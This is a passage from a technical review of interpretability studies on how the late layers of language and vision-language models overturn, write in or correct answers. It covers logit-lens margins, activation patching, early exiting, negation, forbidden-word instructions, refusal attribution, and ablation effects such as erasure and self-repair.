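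The probes show that the models contain more information about letter counts than their answers reveal. The lens results show that the wrong answer takes the lead in the last layers, but not that the right count led before then.

### From the image to the text

When an image shows a red car and the accompanying text calls it blue, many models that accept both images and text answer "blue". In *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a set of 5,969 questions about images, each with an accurate and a false description, to see how support for the correct and false answers changes from layer to layer. They analyzed only the questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five with the accurate description, so a wrong answer with the false description was unlikely to come from poor vision.

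At each layer they computed

log (probability of the image's answer / probability of the text's answer).

They call this the Modal Dominance Ratio. For single-token answers, it is the logit-lens margin between "red" and "blue". Their printed formula applies the output matrix directly to the residual stream, without the final normalisation. If the calculation also left out the normalisation's gain, the readout direction would differ from the one the model uses.

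On questions that LLaVA-1.6-7B, an open model, got wrong because of the false text, the average ratio was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones. When the false text did not mislead the model, the average stayed positive throughout. These averages don't show how many individual questions followed the same pattern.

Li and colleagues also looked for the layer where each prediction changed most abruptly. They found the layer with the largest drop in entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and then searched from there onward for the largest difference between the probability distributions of neighbouring layers. This transition layer typically lay about three quarters of the way through the network, a much less precise location than the chess study gives. The average ratio moved towards the text after the transition in 85 percent of the failures.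 It moved towards the image or held steady in 89 percent of the questions that the model got right despite the false text.

These percentages partly follow from how the researchers sorted the questions. A failure ends with the text's answer ahead, which lowers the average after the transition. A move from −1 to −3 also counts as a shift towards the text, even though the image's answer never led, so the 85 percent is not the share of failures in which the model first favoured the right answer.

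Large transitions also occur on questions that the model gets right, where the later layers usually strengthen the answer supported by the image. Always using the answer from before the transition would correct some errors but lose some of these correct answers.

Li and colleagues' remedy, called CALRD, corrects some answers more than others without needing to know which answer comes from the image. It takes the top answer at the transition layer and records its probability there, D. It then divides that answer's final probability by D and caps the result at 1, which gives a retention score ρ. The strength of the correction is

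λ = D × (1 − ρ),

and the new logits are (1 − λ) times the final logits plus λ times the logits from the transition layer.

Suppose "red" has a probability of 0.8 at the transition and 0.2 at the output. Then ρ is 0.25 and λ is 0.6. If the margin of "red" over "blue" was +1.5 at the transition and −1 at the output, the corrected margin is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1.5 = +0.5, so "red" ranks above "blue". If the probability of "red" had stayed at 0.8, λ would be zero and the output would not change.

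This correction raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.6-7B on the conflicting questions from 42.3 to 49.5 percent. The transition typically occurred at 75 percent of the depth, but using that layer for every question gave only 45.9 percent. Leaving out the retention score gave 45.1 percent. DoLa, an older method that contrasts early and late layers without checking whether a confident answer has faded, lowered the accuracy of another model, InstructBLIP, from 39.6 to 32.7 percent.

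The largest gain across five models and two sets of conflicting questions was 9.4 points. The strongest model, Qwen3-VL, gained between 1.8 and 3.4 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to its late layers already resolving more of the conflicts correctly. All five models also improved on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in the image and contains no false descriptions.

CALRD restores any confident answer that later fades, whether or not the image supports it. Its success on these questions depends on the faded answer usually being right. If the image were misleading and the text correct, the correction could do harm.

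### Misleading examples and early stopping

Much of this work follows *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. It gave models up to 40 labelled texts with the labels consistently swapped, so that every positive review, for instance, was labelled "negative". The models increasingly gave the swapped label to a new text. Accuracy, measured with the logit lens, was similar in the early layers whether the labels in the prompt were right or wrong. The two cases diverged at a "critical layer", after which accuracy fell when the labels were wrong.

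Halawi and colleagues next zeroed the outputs of the layers after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 14 datasets when the example labels were wrong.

| Model | Full model | All late layers zeroed | Late attention only | Late MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
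| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

In GPT-J, removing late attention recovered nearly the whole benefit, while removing the late MLPs had little effect. In Leela, by contrast, most of the reversals happen in the final MLP. GPT-J's attention layers had to fetch the false labels from the examples, whereas Leela's final MLP works on information already at each square. The effect in GPT-NeoX was smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points. GPT-J has 28 layers, so zeroing everything after layer 16 removes a large part of the network and doesn't show that one of the last few layers caused the reversal.

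These experiments also use calibrated accuracy. On a two-label task, an answer counts as right if the correct label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset, even if the other label is more probable. This removes a constant bias towards one label, but it means that a change in accuracy doesn't measure how many margins changed sign.

Halawi and colleagues then found five heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text. They chose the heads using a toy dataset and tested them on the 14 others. Removing the five heads closed an average of 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong labels, while removing five random heads barely helped. On the toy dataset, the chosen heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's. They normalised each head's output separately to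 get this figure, so it isn't comparable to a direct contribution in a cumulative profile.

The meaning of "correct" in this experiment is debatable, because a model that sees 40 consistently swapped labels might reasonably conclude that the task is to swap them. Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" to test whether the models had just learned a new naming scheme. Early stopping then no longer beat chance, so the better answers from the earlier layers had depended on the ordinary meaning of the labels.

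The task is clearer when only one of several examples is false. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) asked Qwen3 and Llama 3 models to infer an arithmetic operation from up to eight examples, one of which followed a different operation. In 81 percent of the cases where the false example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the new answer used that example's operation.

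Jiao and colleagues' probes detected both operations in early and middle layers, but in their lens results, the probabilities of both were close to zero until late in the network and then rose together. The lens results therefore don't show an early right answer that later loses its lead. At the latest layer shown, the right operation had an average probability of 0.393 and the false one 0.221, so the right one still led on average, and the errors must come from prompts that the average conceals. However, they did find late heads that reduced their support for the right operation when a false example was present. Masking a small number of the heads they identified, including some in earlier layers, raised performance by more than 10 percent.

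If late layers add errors from a misleading prompt, stopping early might avoid them. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for prompts whose quality is unknown. The model reads out an answer at successive layers and stops when the answer's probability reaches a threshold. If no layer reaches it, the model answers again without the user's examples or documents. The procedure doesn't allow stopping in the first half of the layers, because early layers often give a wrong answer a high probability.

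They choose the threshold on separate calibration data. The error with the supplied context and early stopping, minus the error of the full model without the context, must stay below a limit on average. With a limit of 0.05, for example, using the context with early stopping may add at most five errors per hundred questions. A statistical procedure selects a threshold that keeps to the limit on new inputs, provided they come from the same distribution as the calibration data. In tests on eight classification tasks with four Llama models, and on question answering with a T5 model, the average difference stayed within the limits.

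Because the limit applies to an average, gains on some prompts can offset losses on others. If misleading prompts add 20 errors per hundred and equally common helpful prompts remove 15, the average increase is 2.5 errors per hundred, which is within a limit of five. Wynn and colleagues found that some tasks require a trade-off between using helpful context and resisting harmful context. They also caution that the method gives no strong guarantee for a particular worst-case prompt.

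### Choosing the best layer after the fact

Any claim that a model had the right answer and lost it faces a statistical objection. A model has one output but dozens of intermediate readings, and a researcher who knows the right answer can search them for a match. If the reading at each layer of a 28-layer model were an independent 50/50 guess between two answers, at least one would almost certainly be right.

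In chess, the large number of legal moves makes lucky guesses less likely, but that alone does not make them rare. Leela has 15 readings before the final one. If each chose at random among 30 legal moves, at least one would find the right first move in 40 percent of positions. If the same layer had to find two right moves in a row, the figure would fall below 2 percent. Real layers resemble one another, so they get fewer independent chances. However, they all tend to favor captures and checks, which gives them better than random odds on puzzles that are usually solved by such moves.

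Sandmann and colleagues count a puzzle as forgotten if any earlier layer solved it, so the objection applies to their total. Their look-ahead tests partly address it, because a lucky choice would not depend on the squares of later moves. The 63.4 percent figure is also less vulnerable to the objection than the total, since it refers to one fixed point in the network. For steering, they chose the strength for each layer on a random half of the general puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The best setting solved 92.4 percent of the held-out puzzles, well above the results for 50 random vectors under the same procedure.

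A milder version of the problem arises when researchers choose the best layer for a whole dataset, because the highest of many noisy accuracies tends to overstate that layer's true accuracy. With 28 independent readings and a standard error of 1.5 points, the best would exceed its true value by about 3 points on average. That could account for the gains that Halawi and colleagues found in GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, but not for the 10 points in GPT-J. They also used the same layer for all datasets, which leaves less room for lucky choices. Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 beat the full model on all but one dataset, and stopping Llama-2-7B after layer 19 beat it on all 14 datasets.

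Wynn and colleagues control for the problem most directly, because they fix the threshold on calibration data before testing it. CALRD also finds its transition layer without using the right answer. Li and colleagues developed CALRD by analyzing their own conflict questions, so PhD-icc, a separate collection of 16,844 pairs of yes-or-no questions with misleading text, is a better test of it. CALRD raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's score on PhD-icc from 28.2 to 36.5 percent.

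Holding out data does not help if a study examines only wrong answers, as Datta and colleagues do in their lens curves. Suppose an intermediate margin is pure noise, positive half of the time whatever the model finally answers. Later layers will then seem to have overturned a right answer in half of the wrong outputs and corrected a wrong one in half of the right outputs. A count of overturned answers is therefore hard to interpret without a count of the answers the same layers corrected, or at least a measurement of how removing those layers affects inputs where they might help. Halawi and colleagues measured the latter in GPT-J, where zeroing the late layers lowered accuracy from 65.5 to 64.0 percent when the example labels were right.

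## Late layers that write in an instruction, a refusal or a correction

In the chess study, late layers caused errors by displacing a winning move. But when a prompt forbids the natural answer, the model makes an error unless something displaces that answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied such prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27.

### Forbidding a word

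Each of Rana's 2,500 prompts has one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana accepted a prompt only if a second language model, which never saw the intended answer, gave the same one. Qwen then answered each prompt in one word, once freely and once with an instruction not to use the natural answer.

The instruction failed more often when the forbidden word was more probable without it. Qwen used the word in 5 percent of sampled answers when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44 percent when it was at least 0.8. For the internal analysis, Rana classified each prompt by the answer Qwen gives when it always picks the most probable token. That answer contained the forbidden word on 624 prompts (failures) and avoided it on 1,876 (successes).

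On prompts where the word's probability started at 0.8 or above, successes and failures look almost the same without the instruction. In the logit lens, the probability stays near zero up to layer 21 and rises steeply in layers 22–27. With the instruction, the probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls in successes, while in failures it keeps rising. The table gives the final probabilities and, for the runs with the instruction, the direct contributions of layer 27 to the word's logit.

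| Outcome | Probability without instruction | Probability with instruction | Layer 27 MLP | Layer 27 attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (465 prompts) | 0.93 | 0.22 | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Failure (438 prompts) | 0.94 | 0.86 | +12.4 | −0.8 |

Some of the contrast follows from the definition of a failure, which requires the forbidden word to be probable at the end. But the definition doesn't explain where the curves separate or why the two groups look alike without the instruction.

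The probabilities are for the word's first token, which can also begin other words. In successful cases, the instruction lowered the probability of the whole word by 0.90 on average, so at most about 0.10 remained. At least half of the 0.22 therefore belonged to other continuations of that token.

Layer 27 adds 3.2 more logits to the forbidden word in failures than in successes, and the MLP accounts for 2.8 of them. Attention lowers the word's logit in both groups. Copy suppression could cause part of this reduction, because the instruction mentions the word. Rana did not break down the attention output by head, so this is a guess.

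These contributions are to one token's logit, so they don't establish that the margin changed sign. Even when Qwen successfully avoids the forbidden word, layer 27 raises that word's logit by 8.5 in total. The word's probability still falls, so either other tokens gained more or the growing stream shrank its existing lead. If layer 27 adds 8.5 to "Paris" and 11 to the word that Qwen gives instead, the margin of "Paris" drops by 2.5. This reverses the decision only if "Paris" was ahead by less than 2.5. Rana does not report the margin over the replacement word, so the number of prompts with a late reversal is unknown.

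### Which layers carry out the instruction

Activation patching gives better evidence that the last layers matter. Rana took 250 prompts, half of them failures, and reran each with the instruction. In each rerun, Rana replaced the residual stream at the last position, after one chosen layer, with its value from the run without the instruction. Other positions kept their original activations, so later layers could still read the instruction there.

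Replacing the stream after any of layers 0–17 changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. In successes, the probability rose by at most 0.07 when the replacement came after layer 25, by 0.24 after layer 26 and by 0.38 after layer 27.

The last of these figures, 0.38, is the instruction's whole effect on these prompts and is little evidence of what layer 27 does. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix follow that layer, so a replacement there must reproduce the answer given without the instruction. The result for layer 25 is more informative, because layers 26 and 27 still removed at least 0.31 of the 0.38 when the stream carried no trace of the instruction up to that point. The last two layers can therefore write in most of the instruction's effect by themselves. No single attention layer explains this, because replacing one layer's attention output never changed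 the probability by more than 0.10.

In failures, the same replacement *lowered* the forbidden word's probability, by up to 0.15. Rana concludes that the instruction had made the word more likely by mentioning it. Most failures probably don't happen this way. The patching sample has equal numbers of prompts from five probability ranges, so only a fifth of its failures come from the highest range, whereas 70 percent of all failures do. In that range, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.19 on average, which was not enough to prevent failure. In the lowest range, it raised the probability by 0.41 in failures.

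Greater attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" does not explain why the model fails to follow the instruction. Rana found that the last position had this attention pattern in 89.6 percent of failures, but also in 92.6 percent of successes. Prompts with the pattern fail about 24 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for all prompts.

The first version of the paper classified failures without measuring how often the same patterns occur in successes. It also applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer, which can distort the end of a logit-lens curve. Rana corrected both errors and reran all the experiments.

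The word's probability rose after the instruction in 27.2 percent of failures and 12.8 percent of successes, so a rise distinguishes the two groups to some extent. But successes are three times as common as failures, so Qwen still avoided the word on most of the prompts where the instruction made it more probable.

### "Not" and a competing shortcut

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures the margin directly for ordinary negation. The study gave six base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair asks for an animal that is indeed an amphibian, and the other for an animal that is *not* an amphibian. Each pair has two fixed answers, such as "frog" and "dog".

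The models gave the right answer the higher logit on 92 to 97 percent of the positive prompts but on only 45 to 58 percent of the negative ones. Yet changing "indeed" to "not" moved the margin in the right direction in at least 95 percent of pairs. For example, if "not" reduces the margin of "frog" over "dog" from +4 to +1, the change is in the right direction, but "frog" still has the higher logit.

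Zhou and colleagues suspected that later attention layers were using a shortcut, promoting words associated with "amphibian" even when "not" came before it. To test this, they restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that each head could attend only to the first token and the current one. Those layers could then no longer retrieve "amphibian" from the prompt. The table shows percentage accuracy on the negative prompts when the restriction started at the layer that gave the best result.

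| Model | Unchanged | Attention restricted | Starting layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

Choosing the best layer on the same prompts used to measure them inflates these gains, though hardly enough to explain 15 to 20 points. Accuracy on the positive prompts was already close to normal at the chosen starting layers, so the restriction didn't simply make the models favour negative answers.

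In Llama-3.1-8B, the shortcut that Zhou and colleagues call a late-layer behaviour occurs just past the middle of the model. They restricted attention in a small window of layers and measured accuracy on negative prompts. Accuracy fell sharply when the window was around layer 14, where the model needs attention to process "not", and rose when it was around layer 17. Restricting attention much closer to the output made little difference. The shortcut therefore acts soon after the model processes the negation, and attention in the last few layers contributes little to the error.

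The logit-lens results show that some margins change sign. Mistral's final normalisation has no bias, so its lens margin and cumulative profile have the same sign at every layer. The lens favoured the right answer on 61.6 percent of negative prompts at layer 17, but the full model did so on only 45.2 percent. So on at least 16 percent of the prompts, the running total went from right to wrong in the second half of the network. In Llama-3.1, the best lens accuracy was only 3 points above the final accuracy. Restricting attention improved that model's accuracy much more, which suggests that its later layers also contain useful steps that the lens skips.

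Saved copies of OLMo-2 from different stages of training make it less likely that the models scored near 50 percent because they were guessing. OLMo-2's accuracy on negative prompts dropped sharply early in training, then recovered and levelled off. A learned preference for the positive answer would produce such a drop, while a model that guessed throughout would have stayed near 50 percent.

The middle layers also raise the scores of alternatives to the forbidden concept. For "not gas", attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B promoted "solid". Zhou and colleagues used a language model to annotate the words that the layers promoted or suppressed. In more than 80 percent of examples, it found that some promoted words were related to the negated phrase, and in more than 30 percent, that some suppressed words were related to the original concept. The annotator had ten words from each of nine layers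 to search, so the first figure may be too high. Still, it suggests that a model can carry out a "not" largely by raising the score of the alternative (B), with less need for a late layer to lower the score of the original concept (A).

### A wrong lead corrected late

Late layers can also correct a wrong preference. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, looked for such corrections in 17 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, using 278 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair differ in one element, such as a negation, and have the same two candidate answers, with a different one correct in each prompt. At every layer, Deng computed

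D(l) = margin on the first prompt − margin on the second prompt.

Taking the difference removes any constant preference for one answer word. In many pairs, D(l) had the wrong sign in the middle layers and the right sign at the output, where every model had a pair accuracy of at least 97 percent. Deng uses the term "wrong-dip" for the largest excursion in the wrong direction between 25 and 90 percent of the depth.

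A wrong-dip can occur even when the model favours the right answer to one of the prompts. Suppose answer A is right on the first prompt and B on the second. If a middle layer has margins for A over B of +1 on the first and +1.5 on the second, then D(l) is −0.5, which counts as a wrong-dip. The first margin already favours the right answer, so only the second needs to change sign.

The logit lens also exaggerated the dip in some models. Deng checked this by copying the middle-layer stream into a neutral prompt and letting the model finish from there. For Llama, the lens had given an average dip of 0.72, but this causal test gave 0.023. The causal dips were larger in Qwen2.5. At 3 billion parameters and above, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models had clearly larger causal dips than the base models, while Llama-3-8B showed a small difference in the opposite direction. Late correction therefore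 seems to depend at least as much on a model's training as on its size.

To test whether the last layers make the correction, Deng scaled down what the final 15 percent of layers add to the stream. Removing their contributions entirely lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 only from 98 to 95 percent, so most of the right answers did not depend on a correction that late. The answers that changed were mostly for pairs with large dips, with 11 percent changing in the third with the largest dips and none in the third with the smallest. On a second task, about who did something to whom, the figures were 29.3 and 3.4 percent.

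Deng also applied low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with a simpler approximation, to late MLPs in two small Qwen2.5 models. This changed the answers to high-dip items three to seven times as often as the answers to low-dip items. Quantization, which stores every weight with fewer bits, showed no such pattern. It disturbs all layers, so there is no particular reason to expect it to affect late corrections most.

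The link to late layers is less specific than these two results suggest. Removing parts of the middle MLPs in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B also harmed high-dip items more than others. Large dips may partly mark items that are difficult for the model at any depth, but difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because a small final margin predicted failures under quantization better than the dip did.

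Training can reduce the need for the correction. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with a penalty on wrong margins in the middle layers. This cut the causal dip from 0.230 to 0.068, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 0.378. Both versions answered nearly every test item correctly, but after low-rank compression of the middle layers, accuracy was 94.3 percent for the version trained with the penalty and 87.2 percent for the other.

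### The layers that write a refusal

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) used two attribution methods to find where Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages, writes a refusal. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Nearly all of them replace the single MLP with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of many smaller MLPs.

On prompts that the model refused, direct logit attribution to the refusal token gave −3.0 for the experts in layer 17, +2.5 for the experts in layer 18 and −2.0 for attention in layer 18. On a cumulative profile, layer 17 would appear to work against the refusal.

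The second method multiplies each sublayer's output by the gradient of the score with respect to that output. Assuming the model responds linearly, this estimates the sublayer's total effect on the score, including the part that passes through later layers. It gave +9.5 for the experts in layer 18 and −8.9 for the attention in the same layer, with every other layer near zero. Kompella and Mahajan trust this estimate more because the direct contributions partly cancel.

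Both methods' results for layer 17 could be correct if layer 18 offsets what layer 17 writes. This can't explain the results for the experts in layer 18, because no later layer follows. Their direct and total effects should be equal apart from the final normalisation, so +2.5 and +9.5 are hard to reconcile. The gradient estimate places the net effect at layer 18, but this effect is only +0.6, the difference between two large numbers. Both methods score a single token, so neither shows that another response scored higher before the last layers.

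### Choosing an option and choosing its letter

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier example of a late switch, in multiple-choice questions whose four options were labelled Q, Z, R and X. The logit lens showed that Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, although those labels were not in the prompt. Olmo switched abruptly to Q, Z, R and X at layer 29 of 32, and Qwen did so at layer 23 of 28.

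The margin of A over Q could change sign at such a layer while the model favours the first option throughout. Patching experiments in Olmo are consistent with this. When the labels were A to D, the model settled on a label at layer 24. When the labels were unusual letters, copying in the residual stream transferred the new label reliably only from layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the chosen option and layer 29 may encode the label at that position.

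They also found that Olmo's MLPs raised the logits of all four answer labels by similar amounts, while attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 separated the correct label from the others. Similarly, part of the +9.7 that Qwen's last MLP added to the forbidden word's logit may be an increase that competing words also received.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) separates the choice of an option from the choice of its label, using linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Just after the last option in the prompt, probes on the middle layers could identify the winning option. When the researchers shuffled the labels but left the options in place, these probes still found the winner's position but no longer its label. At the tokens just before the answer, probes on the late layers still found the label but no longer the position.

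When Wong and colleagues patched only the directions that the probes used, the effect was negligible just after the options but large at the last token before the answer. So although a linear probe can read the early choice, the model does not seem to use it in that form to produce the letter.

### "So" and "yet"

Transformers make some decisions before their last layers. *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) tests Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on completing sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ____ to run" with "able" or "unable". Replacing "yet" with "so" reverses the right answer. The paper also uses verbs with a negative sense, as in breaking rules, after which "so" calls for "unable". The connecting word alone therefore doesn't determine the answer.

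Bhattacharyya and Wein copied activations from the "so" version of a sentence into the "yet" version and vice versa. Copying the residual stream at the last position had little effect in early layers but flipped the answer from around layer 15 of 32. Copying the attention output of a single later layer did not flip it, and copying MLP outputs had little effect at any depth. They conclude that the later layers mostly pass on a decision that the model has already made. Their test set had only 30 sentences, so the exact layer may differ on other material.

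This result differs from that of the forbidden-word experiment, in which a replacement after layer 25 of Qwen barely changed the answer because the last two layers could read the instruction again. In the "so" and "yet" sentences, the original connecting word also remained available at its own position, but the later layers did not use it to restore the original answer.

Bhattacharyya and Wein also projected each attention output onto the direction that separates the two answers. The outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to favour "unable" whichever answer was right, while layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly favoured "able". Layer 22's preference could change the sign of a cumulative profile well after the patching results suggest that the model has settled on its answer.

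## Testing a reversal by removing or replacing the layer

A cumulative profile can change sign at a layer even if removing that layer wouldn't change the answer. This might be true of layer 22 in the "so" and "yet" sentences. To check a layer, we can remove it, rerun everything after it, and see whether the earlier answer returns. For the last MLP, we can already read the result from the profile.

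### Removing the last MLP

Only the final normalisation and the output matrix follow the last MLP, so setting its output to zero is the same as subtracting that output from the final stream. If the model adds no constants after normalising, the earlier formula for such a subtraction gives the new margin,

M′ = (s/s′) × (M − c),

where c is the MLP's direct contribution. M − c is the running total before the MLP, so the new margin has the same sign as that total. If the total was +2.5 and the MLP contributed −3.1, removing the MLP is certain to put A back ahead of B, though A's lead may be larger or smaller than 2.5.

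A constant after the normalisation can break this rule when the total is close to zero, as in the earlier example, where the last layer changed the decision only by raising the scale.

Zeroing the last MLP mainly checks the calculation, because the result follows from arithmetic. It does show that B won on this prompt only because of the MLP's output, as in the chess puzzles where Leela's final MLP overturned the decision. We need other experiments to learn why the MLP produced that output.

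### Removing anything earlier

Subtracting the last attention sublayer's contribution can predict the wrong sign, because the last MLP receives that sublayer's output. Suppose the total is +1 before attention, attention contributes −2 and the MLP contributes −0.5, so the final margin is −1.5. Subtracting attention's contribution predicts a margin of +0.5. But removing attention also changes the MLP's input. If the MLP then contributes −1.5 instead of −0.5, the margin is −0.5 and B still wins, even though attention made the total negative in the original run. In models that run attention and the MLP in parallel, the last MLP doesn't receive the last attention output, so subtraction predicts the right sign for either sublayer.

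The prediction gets worse for earlier layers because every later layer can change its output in response. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the total effect of replacing a component's output as the change in the score when the model recomputes everything downstream. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep their original outputs. If the final scale is frozen, the indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

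A layer's contribution in the cumulative profile is the direct effect of zeroing it, with the sign reversed. In Wendler's note, the formula for a head's indirect effect includes everything that later layers write, even what they would have written without the head. Ablating the head measures only the resulting change in what those layers write.

The running total before a layer does predict the sign of the margin if that layer and every layer after it are zeroed. For a layer well before the end, zeroing them all is a much larger intervention than removing that layer alone.

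### What to put in the layer's place

Replacing a layer's output with zero, an average, or its output on another prompt (resample ablation) can lead to different conclusions about whether the decision would return to A. In this invented example, the running total before the last MLP is +1.5, and the final scale stays fixed.

| Output of the last MLP | Its contribution | Margin | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
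| Original | −3.0 | −1.5 | B |
| Zero | 0 | +1.5 | A |
| Average over many prompts | −2.0 | −0.5 | B |
| From another prompt, first draw | −0.5 | +1.0 | A |
| From another prompt, second draw | −3.6 | −2.1 | B |

This MLP pushes towards B by 2 nats on an average prompt and by 3 on this one. Zero ablation removes the whole push, while mean ablation removes only the extra 1 nat specific to this prompt. If the decision returns to A under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, the layer's average push was enough to reverse it. The constant vector in GPT-2's last MLP, described earlier, is a push of this kind.

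The average also depends on which prompts go into it. If B is "John" and the average covers sentences in which either name may be right, most of the support for one particular name cancels, but a general preference for "John" remains. With resample ablation, a single draw is weak evidence. McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts and found large differences between them, so the share of draws in which A returns is more useful.

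Zeroing a layer before the last has another disadvantage, because later layers then receive a stream unlike any in training. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how each kind of ablation changed the final normalisation scale. They removed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and examined the 2 percent of tokens to which the head contributed most. The scale shrank on 91 percent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. They recommend either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation.

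### Heads that erase an earlier head

Early components can make large direct contributions that later components cancel. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model trained on web text and Python code. To track how much of one head's output b remained in the stream a, they computed the projection ratio

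a · b / |b|².

The ratio is 1 when the stream contains b in full and 0 when the stream has no component along b's direction. For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed a median of 90.7 percent of its output.

The erasing heads' output could oppose L0H2's by coincidence. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the stream that the erasing heads use to compute their value vectors, which are the vectors a head averages. The ratio after the layer was then 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to L0H2's output.

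They next compared direct contributions to the margin between the model's two top tokens, at every position of 30 training texts. To isolate the erasure, they ran the six heads with and without L0H2's output in their input and kept only the difference. The contributions of this difference had a correlation of −0.702 with those of L0H2. The fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so for each nat L0H2 added to a margin, the erasing heads removed about 0.6 nats on average.

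A cumulative profile would show support for an answer that later heads removed, but that support may not have depended on the prompt. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", GELU-4L gives "bottom" a log-probability 1.07 nats higher than "top", and head L0H2 appears to contribute to that difference. Janiak and colleagues reran L0H2 on 300 unrelated texts, and its contribution hardly changed. The contributions of the other heads with the largest effects changed a lot in the same test.

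An erasing head can therefore pass an ablation test without overturning a decision. Removing it would leave L0H2's output in the stream, restoring some of the lead for "bottom", although that lead never reflected the prompt. A better test is to remove the earlier component and see whether the later head's opposing output disappears too. Janiak and colleagues also recommend testing prompts with different right answers, because a contribution that ignores the prompt then tends to average out.

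Their evidence comes from one head in one small model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern between neighbouring layers in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was typically between −0.15 and −0.3. If the two output vectors have equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first added. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the pattern.

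To test whether the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's output in the stream that the second receives. Doubling that output increased the second layer's opposition to it, and removing it often turned the opposition into support, especially in early layers. In those cases the second layer partly supplied what was missing. Of the most prominent directions in the first layer's output, the second layer cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others by about half.

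The opposition is strongest in the first two thirds of the network, so it matters more for interpreting the middle of a profile than for explaining reversals near the end. Cosine similarity over the whole stream also doesn't show whether the margin moved.

### Later layers that make up for the loss

McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured the logit of the model's top token relative to the average logit. For most layers, replacing the output lowered this logit by less than the layer had directly contributed. If later layers depended on the replaced layer, the logit should have fallen by at least as much as that contribution.

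Two changes in later layers account for the difference. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the same answer. They call this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less once the answer had less support. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

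Later attention supplied much of the response to ablations in early layers, but late MLPs supplied almost all of it when layer 23 was ablated. For layer 23, the size of the missing direct contribution explained 92 percent of the variance in the response. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. An earlier explanation had attributed self-repair to dropout.

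Erasure and self-repair can produce the same ablation result for opposite reasons. Suppose one component adds 2 nats to A's margin. In erasure, a second component always subtracts what the first added, so removing the first doesn't change the final margin because A had no net support from the pair. In self-repair, the second component adds 2 nats only when the first is missing, so the final margin is again unchanged, but A has the 2 nats of support in both runs. The cumulative profile of the intact run distinguishes the two cases, since A's lead falls back only under erasure.

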